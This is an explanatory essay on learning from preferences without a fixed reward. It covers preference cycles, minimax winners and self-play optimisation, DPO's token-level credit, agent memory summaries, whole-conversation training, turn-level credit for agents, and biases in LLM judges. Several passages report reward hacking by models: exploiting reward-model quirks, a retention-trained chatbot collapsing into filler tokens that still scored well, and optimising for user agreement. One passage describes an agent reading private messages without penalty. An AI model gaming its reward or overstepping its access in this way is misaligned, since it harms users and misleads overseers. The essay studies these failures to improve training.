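Mia and Sam prefer quick to careful, Mia and Noor prefer careful to quiet, and Noor and Sam prefer quiet to quick. Each run therefore beats one of the other two with a win rate of 2/3 and loses to the third by the same margin. Individual people can also make intransitive choices. Wang and colleagues cite a 1969 study by Tversky that found this, as does *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024).

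A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the residents' answers gives all three runs the same score. But with a finite number of answers, one run will score slightly higher by chance. If that is the quick run, an agent that maximises the learned reward will tidy quickly every time, even though two of the three residents prefer the quiet run.

### The minimax winner

A learner can look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, instead of a run that beats all others. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose run the rater prefers scores a point, the minimax winner is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. It is also called the von Neumann winner or, in voting theory, a maximal lottery.

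In the flat, the minimax winner picks each kind of run a third of the time. Against a rival that is always quick, its win rate is

⅓ × ½ (quick against quick) + ⅓ × ⅓ (careful against quick) + ⅓ × ⅔ (quiet against quick) = ½.

By symmetry, the even mixture also ties with a rival that is always careful and with one that is always quiet. Any other rival is a mixture of these three, so the even mixture ties with it too.

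The mixture can be uneven. Suppose quick beats careful 90% of the time, while careful beats quiet and quiet beats quick only 60% of the time. The minimax winner is then two-thirds quiet, one-sixth quick and one-sixth careful. Quiet tidying has the largest share, despite having no large win, because it beats the quick run that would otherwise dominate.

A minimax winner exists for any set of win rates, as long as policies can be random, but people may not want a random policy. Alternating seems fair to three residents with different tastes. It makes less sense if one tired rater produced the cycle by mistake, because the robot would then vary its behaviour for no good reason.

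The minimax winner also does not account for how much better one run is than another. Swamy and colleagues write that it coincides with the optimal policy whenever an underlying reward explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues add the condition that actions have deterministic results, and the example from Xu and colleagues shows why this condition is needed. If the rater makes no errors, the minimax winner is the policy that always earns 0.01, even though the other policy earns ten times as much on average. If the rater instead follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, the policy with the higher average wins 52% of the time.

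### Self-Play Preference Optimization

One way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, but this is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough, because the game is symmetric and two identical players would make identical updates. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), lets a policy compete with its own recent runs:

1. Keep a queue of the last 10 to 100 trajectories.
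2. Run the current policy once.
3. Ask the rater to compare the new trajectory with each one in the queue. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and take the average.
4. Divide this average equally among the steps of the trajectory and pass the shares to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue, remove the oldest, and repeat.

In the shelf example, suppose half the runs in the queue are correct and the rater makes no errors. A new correct run ties with half the queue and beats the other half, so it gets a reward of 0.5, while an incorrect run gets −0.5. Once 90% of the queue is correct, a new correct run gets 0.1 and an incorrect one gets −0.9. The reward measures how much a run improves on current behaviour.

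SPO therefore needs no reward model, but the agent still receives a number at every step. Equal shares preserve the optimal policies but bring back the earlier problem with value estimates. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that equal shares sped up learning considerably.

When preferences form a cycle, SPO's policy keeps changing. If the robot tidies quickly, quiet runs start to win. Once it tidies quietly, careful runs win, and after that quick ones. The theorem guarantees that the average of all the policies during training approaches the minimax winner, but not that the final policy does.

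This happened in one experiment, where a simulated ant could walk in any direction. A scripted preference ranked each direction below the one 45 degrees further round, with a bonus for going further from the centre. The minimax winner spreads its runs evenly around a circle. Over training, the ant's final positions traced out circles, but at any one time it favoured a particular direction, so keeping only the last policy would give an ant that walks one way. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, but this doesn't solve the problem, because in a cycle every direction loses to another.

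The other experiments compared SPO with a reward model that scored single steps and that the researchers updated throughout training:

- **Three options in a cycle.** SPO found almost exactly the right mixture. The reward model usually led to a policy that always chose the same option.
- **Preferences based on a sum of step rewards.** SPO learned as fast as the reward model or faster, although these preferences suit a reward model perfectly.
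- **The same preferences with random errors.** SPO kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors across many answers, and SPO has no equivalent.
- **A limit on the last quarter of a run.** The agent had to earn as much as possible without exceeding a set reward in the final quarter. An agent that behaved the same way throughout could earn at most four times the limit. SPO consistently earned more than that, while the reward model often failed to.

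The last result is the most relevant to history-dependent preferences. The policies had no memory, so they must have used some clue in the state, such as the robot's posture or position, to behave differently late in the run. The result shows that a step-reward model can fail where whole-run comparisons succeed. Swamy and colleagues didn't test a reward model with memory, such as the Preference Transformer, so we don't know from this result whether SPO would beat one.

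A program made every comparison in these experiments, so no human effort was needed. With a queue of 10 to 100 trajectories, 1,000 runs require 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons. To use SPO with people, researchers would probably have to train a network to predict people's preferences and use its predictions instead. Such a network can represent cyclic preferences, which a reward model can't, but some of its predictions would be wrong. Swamy and colleagues did not test this version.

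### Optimal policies without a reward

When preferences don't form cycles, a single best policy can exist even if no reward expresses the goal. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this in a Direct Preference Process, which consists of an environment that may depend on history and a ranking of lotteries over whole trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a higher-ranked lottery.

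Their reward may depend on the entire history, so the shelf rater's preference counts as expressible. Such a reward exists exactly when the ranking meets the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can exist without continuity, and with a weaker axiom called consistency in place of independence. Consistency requires that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains at least as good when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Unlike independence, it allows a strict preference to become a tie.

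Suppose a rater considers any chance of hitting a child unacceptable. Among plans with no such risk, the rater prefers faster deliveries. Among plans with some risk, only the size of the risk matters. The rater therefore strictly prefers a safe fast delivery to a safe slow one. But if we replace each delivery with a 50% chance of that delivery and a 50% chance of an accident, the rater ranks the two plans equally because they carry the same risk. This breaks independence, so neither a single reward nor the ordered lists of rewards that Shakerinava and colleagues propose can express the preference. The preference is still consistent, so an optimal policy exists.

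The agent can find this policy by working backwards. After each history, it picks the action whose resulting lottery ranks highest, assuming it will also choose the best actions later. This works because consistency guarantees that improving the plan for one possible future never makes the overall plan worse.

Completeness and transitivity aren't enough without consistency. Suppose an environment begins with a coin toss. Before the toss, the rater wants a robot to use its horn as little as possible, but if the coin lands heads, the rater then wants it to use the horn as much as possible. The best plan before the toss is never to use the horn, which is the worst plan after heads, so no policy is best at both times. The earlier rater who tolerated one spill in ten on average also violates consistency, so the theorem doesn't apply to that rater.

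The paper also shows when an agent can act optimally without remembering the full history. Suppose its policy depends only on a summary of the history, such as the robot's current position. An optimal policy of this kind exists exactly when, for every summary and point in time, some single action is best after all the histories that share that summary. The injured tourist's preference meets this condition even if the summary omits the injury, but the shelf rater's meets it only if the summary includes the shelf of origin. Unlike Han and colleagues' condition, this one is both necessary and sufficient.

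These results show that the goal of learning makes sense without a reward, but not how to learn the ranking from a reasonable number of answers.

### What the extra generality costs

Finding a minimax winner from scratch takes a lot of computation. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives a method with a regret bound for a broad class of preferences, but Wang and colleagues describe it as computationally inefficient even in environments small enough to fit in a table. The theoretical version of SPO updates a separate rule for every history. With 10-step runs and 4 available actions, its guarantee requires about 890,000 rounds to get within 0.1 of the minimax winner, on a scale where a certain win is 1 and a certain loss is −1.

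Wang and colleagues found an efficient method for preferences that depend only on how a run ends. They run two learners, each in its own copy of the environment. After both finish, the rater compares their final states, and the learner with the preferred one receives a reward of 1 at the last step. Each learner uses an algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably from run to run, because its reward depends on what the other learner does. In small environments this takes a reasonable amount of computation, and it works even if the preferences form a cycle.

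The restriction to final states still allows preferences that depend on earlier events, because an augmented state can carry the shelf of origin, a running peak or a count through to the end of the run. If a short record of the past is enough, learning is practical even from preferences with cycles. When no short record exists, Wang and colleagues adapt a more general method, but they claim efficient computation only for the final-state case.

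Even with additive rewards, the guarantees can require an unrealistic number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues work backwards from the last step and, in each state, compare runs that start with different actions. With H steps, S states, A actions and an allowed shortfall of ε, this takes on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons. For 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a shortfall of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. DPPO and the system of Christiano and colleagues worked with hundreds because neural networks can generalise between similar situations, but neither has a comparable guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs.

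Most designers will therefore want to check whether their raters' preferences really have no utility before they give up on one. Comparing a few kinds of run in pairs would help. If quick runs beat careful ones and careful runs beat quiet ones, each with a win rate of 2/3, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that quick runs beat quiet ones 80% of the time. In the residents' flat, they do so only 33% of the time, which makes the preferences cyclic. If the cycle disappears when the designer looks at each resident's answers separately, each resident can have an ordinary utility, and the designer still has to decide how to share the robot among them.

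## What changes when the behaviour is a language model's text or actions?

A half-written answer contains every word that came before, unlike a robot's position, which doesn't show where the robot has been. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the prompt and all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Any judgement of a complete answer, however the rater reached it, is then a Markovian reward on the last token, because the state at that point contains the whole answer.

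For example, a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the rater wants the first and last sentences of the answer to agree.

| First sentence | Last sentence | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| It is open on Mondays. | So you can go this Monday. | 1 |
| It is open on Mondays. | So you can't go this Monday. | 0 |
| It is closed on Mondays. | So you can go this Monday. | 0 |
| It is closed on Mondays. | So you can't go this Monday. | 1 |

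These are the scores from the shelf example, so no fixed reward for each sentence can reproduce them. But unlike in the corridor, where the two beginnings look alike, the state still includes the first sentence when the model starts its last one. A reward of 1 or 0 on the last token therefore reproduces the table exactly.

The memorylessness and additivity axioms restrict preferences only when different histories lead to the same state. Here, only one history leads to each state, so they rule nothing out. The other axioms can still fail, and raters with different tastes can still produce preference cycles.

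The drawback is that the same state almost never occurs twice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so learning depends on how well the neural network generalises from its training texts.

The reward also still arrives late. Suppose the model opens with either sentence half the time and picks its ending at random. It writes that the museum is closed and that the user can go on Monday, and scores 0. Half of its answers are consistent whichever way they open, so the opening didn't change the expected score and the ending lowered it by 0.5. Now suppose the model ends with "you can go" 90% of the time, whatever came first. Opening with "closed" lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.1, so the opening accounts for 0.4 of the loss and the ending for 0.1. The answer and its score are the same in both cases, but each sentence's share of the loss depends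 on what else the model was likely to write.

### One action or many

A learner can avoid working out how much each token contributed to the reward by treating the whole answer as a single action. The prompt is then the state, and the model receives one reward for its answer. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard RLHF mixes this view with the token-by-token one. The reward model scores the answer as one action, but the reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model on individual tokens. It also applies a penalty at every token for diverging from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

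Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, starts from the single-action view and needs no separate reward model. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The best policy π\* then multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

reward = β log [π\*(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

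The last term cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. DPO's score for a whole answer is therefore also

the sum over tokens of β log [π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)].

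The first two answers in the table are identical up to "can" or "can't". If the reference model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then with β at 1 their terms are log 1.6 = 0.47 and log 0.4 = −0.92. The earlier terms cancel, and if the two models give the same probabilities to the words that follow, the scores differ by 1.39. The predicted preference for the consistent answer is then 80%.

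Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the optimal policy, each term equals the token's reward plus the change in the value of the text. This is the optimal advantage, which Contrastive Preference Learning also uses. Each term can depend on everything written before it, so adding the terms doesn't require the assumption that failed for the shelves.

The paper's evidence that DPO finds the right tokens is one worked example and a few more like it. The example uses a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, and inserts a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The token scores singled out the two errors and changed little elsewhere. Keeping the five most likely partial answers during search, instead of one, raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the answers became much longer and the win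 rate fell.

It is less clear how much a learner loses by getting only a final verdict. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models for mathematics trained on labels for each step with models trained on labels for whole solutions. The models trained on steps were better at picking the best of 500 solutions, whatever the amount of training data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. It suggests that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But polynomial factors can be large. For a run of 50 steps, a factor of 50² would mean 2,500 times as much data.

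### When the text leaves out part of the past

Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once. In *CompactionRL* (2026), an agent close to this limit writes a summary of its work, then continues from the summary and its most recent steps. Suppose a user's first message asked the agent not to email a client before Friday, and the summary omits this. A run with that instruction and a run without it can then continue from the same text, like the two starts that lead into the corridor. The user would object to a Thursday email in the first run but welcome it in the second.

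The summary is a learned memory, and its quality affects the agent's performance. When *CompactionRL* kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, success on software tasks changed too. *RECAP* (2026) notes that the final outcome is a poor guide to the quality of any one summary, because a summary's effect depends on many later actions and on later summaries that build on it. *RECAP* therefore adds a training signal that evaluates each summary directly.

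Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, note that an agent's full interaction history can serve as the state even when part of the environment is hidden. But the reward may still depend on something the history doesn't contain, such as an earlier change to the agent's tools or environment. For example, the same text can deserve different scores depending on whether a colleague edited a file before the run began, and a learner that sees only the history can only predict the average of those scores.

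Users also remember earlier conversations. Someone who asked for short answers last week may be annoyed by a long one today, even if they don't repeat the request. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores preferences from earlier sessions and retrieves them later. In a second session, with no complaints to signal these preferences, the system violated far fewer of them than a plain baseline did. A rule calculated the satisfaction scores, so the test shows that the memory worked but not how people who remember earlier sessions would have rated the system.

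### Conversations judged as a whole

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani et al. (2024) train a model on comparisons of complete conversations. They argue that judging one reply at a time can be misleading. A chatbot that asks for more details may seem less helpful than one that answers immediately, even though the user's response lets it give a better answer.

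Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) uses self-play to look for a policy that no other policy beats. The current policy generates two conversations from the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which one a rater would prefer. A second network learns to predict, from any point in a conversation, how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred. Training then increases the probability of replies that raise this chance, with a penalty for straying from a reference model.

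The MTPO experiments used a teacher model that explained topics to a student model. The single-turn baseline learned from pairs of replies, which a judge compared by their expected effect on the rest of the conversation. The table shows how often Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations to the second's. The MTPO results are for a variant that plays against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

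| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

A stronger single-turn baseline continued the conversation to its end from each of two replies before comparing them. MTPO still beat it 63% of the time, as judged by a smaller model. Shani and colleagues suggest that the baseline's comparisons go out of date as the policy changes.

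A language model supplied all the preferences in the teaching task, so these results don't show what people value in a conversation. The argument about clarifying questions concerns looking ahead, which doesn't require memory. Repetition is a clearer example of a judgement that depends on earlier replies. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a role-playing chatbot that ends every reply to a distressed user with a question. Each reply seems engaging on its own, but the conversation as a whole is mechanical.

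Three professional annotators held 50-turn conversations with five chatbots and rated them. A model that judged whole sessions agreed with the annotators about which of two chatbots had better interactive ability 73% of the time, compared with only 20% for a model that judged single turns. Guessing would give 50%, so the turn-level model usually preferred the chatbot the annotators had ranked lower, as one would expect if it rewarded habits that become tiresome. Scoring whole sessions against a list of specific criteria raised agreement to 83%.

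The gains from training on whole sessions were smaller. Human ratings averaged 3.37 after session-level DPO and 3.22 after ordinary turn-level DPO. With GRPO, another training method, they averaged 3.35 for the session-level version and 3.34 for the turn-level one. The automatic judge that supplied the rewards gave the two GRPO versions 4.46 and 4.30, a much larger gap. Much of that improvement may therefore appear only in the judge's scores.

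Suitable training data are also scarce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC* that paired conversations in standard preference datasets usually differ only in the last turn. They generated 31,000 pairs in which hidden instructions made one conversation worse at every turn, and trained a reward model on these and 73,000 ordinary pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred conversations guided by this model to those guided by one trained on the ordinary pairs alone. But Gemini had also generated the extra conversations, so the new reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences.

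Judging whole conversations doesn't prevent a model from exploiting its reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that models trained over several turns used some of the same tricks as models trained on single replies, such as asking several questions in one message.

Verdicts that arrive days later are even harder to learn from. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied whether users return to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by a mix of 26 signals, such as whether the user gained an insight, raised predicted retention more than twice as much as choosing them by the predicted chance of a return. Rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the mix's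 gain, but objectives of this kind also led simulated users to write shorter messages. One training method's replies collapsed into a repeated filler token but still scored well on predicted retention. In a live test, the policy the company deployed did improve retention, though a user who comes back has not necessarily been helped.

### Whole-run and step rewards for agents

Language-model agents use tools over dozens of turns, and most receive a single reward for the final result. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) places that reward on the last token the agent writes and gives every earlier token zero. Training often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every turn of an above-average attempt then becomes more likely, including turns that did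 not affect the result.

Pernot and Retault calculate how much it helps to credit each turn separately. A coding agent may make a few decisive choices, such as which file to change, among many routine turns. On average the routine turns don't push the policy in any particular direction, but they add noise to each update. If ρ is the share of turns that matter, the advantage of crediting turns separately grows as 1/√ρ. This factor is 5 when 2 turns in 50 matter and 10 when 1 in 100 does. In a toy environment built to fit the theory, the formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured advantage. The formula assumes accurate estimates of what each turn is worth, and the benefit levels off when those estimates are poor.

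*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison on realistic tasks. Suppose a user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off. An agent that only reads the list of alarms fails, and so does one that moves the first alarm but switches off only one of the others. *ProCredit* reruns the task's automatic checks after every turn, so the second agent gets credit for two of the three checks, at the turns where it passed them.

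The table shows results for three sizes of model trained on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed on the normal test set, then on a harder one that includes unfamiliar apps. The middle column of results is the important control, because it uses the same total score for each run as the last column but gives that score to all turns alike.

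| Parameters | Final success only | Progress added to the run's score | Progress also credited to each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3, 46.5 | 65.4, 47.8 | 71.5, 53.0 |
| 9 billion | 72.8, 60.8 | 74.8, 62.2 | 78.2, 63.9 |
| 35 billion | 75.0, 66.7 | 76.4, 65.1 | 78.7, 68.1 |

Crediting the right turn helped in all six cases, whereas adding progress to the run's score made little consistent difference. The evidence is strongest for the smallest model. For the larger ones, the gains are similar in size to the variation between the three training runs for each method.

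Step rewards can also hurt performance. A 35-billion-parameter model trained with a method called GiGPO, using the same progress rewards, completed only 57.0% of the normal tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to GiGPO's discount factor of 0.95, which led to shorter runs that failed the harder tasks. The best reward scheme may also depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

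The progress rewards are potential-based, so they suit goals that depend only on the result. An agent that sets the alarms correctly loses no reward for reading private messages along the way.

### How well people and models judge long runs

Someone has to read the run to notice that kind of fault. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether a language model can do this, using 100 correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent and 300 copies, each with one fault inserted. In 200 of the copies, the fault left the final reply unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

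A judge with 14 billion parameters, given only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the correct runs. In this setup, however, it missed most of the promises the agent had invented in its reply. A smaller model flagged every correct run.

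A judge's written notes can also describe a problem that its scores don't capture. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one conversation, a customer with items already in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway, which is alarming only if the allergy is considered together with the cart's contents. Across 220 conversations, the judge's notes described 114 problems with carts or confirmations. Its form offered only the categories "intent", "personalization" and "brand voice", so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". A reward model trained on those scores would learn little about these problems.

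People seem to agree more about whether a run succeeded than about where it went wrong. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on a phone agent's success 88% of the time. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs who read long failed runs chose the same step as the root cause only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the runs were different and two people are far more likely to agree by chance on a yes/no question than on one step among many. Still, asking people how much each step contributed to a long run's failure would produce noisy labels.

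The order of two candidates can also affect a model judge's verdict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that on one dataset, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs when the two long texts swapped places. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken conversations, people showed almost no preference for either position, but they favoured longer responses by 12.9%, and model judges did so by 17.3%.

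The same concern about length applies to agents' runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes padding a correct run with useless steps and counting how often a judge prefers the padded version. Length could also hide mistakes. Suppose two agents each fail half their tasks, but one has short runs and the other has long ones. A judge that misses 10% of failures in short runs and 40% in long ones, and never marks a success as a failure, would report a success rate of 55% for the first agent and 70% for the second. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so researchers can't assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. Its planned test of run length has not yet been done.

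Two studies give a little evidence about which part of a conversation counts most. *Tartan* (2018) trained a network on 15,576 user-rated conversations with Amazon's Alexa. Its typical error was 1.04 when it read the whole conversation, 1.24 when it read only the second half, and 1.44 when it read only the first. Endings may matter more to users, but the first halves were also more scripted, and conversations that broke down did so at the end. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the first and last messages both had extra influence on how happy people felt after talking to a chatbot, which is different from how they would rate it. Neither study moved the same good or bad turn from one end of a conversation to the other, so neither can separate the effect of a turn's position from the effect of its content.
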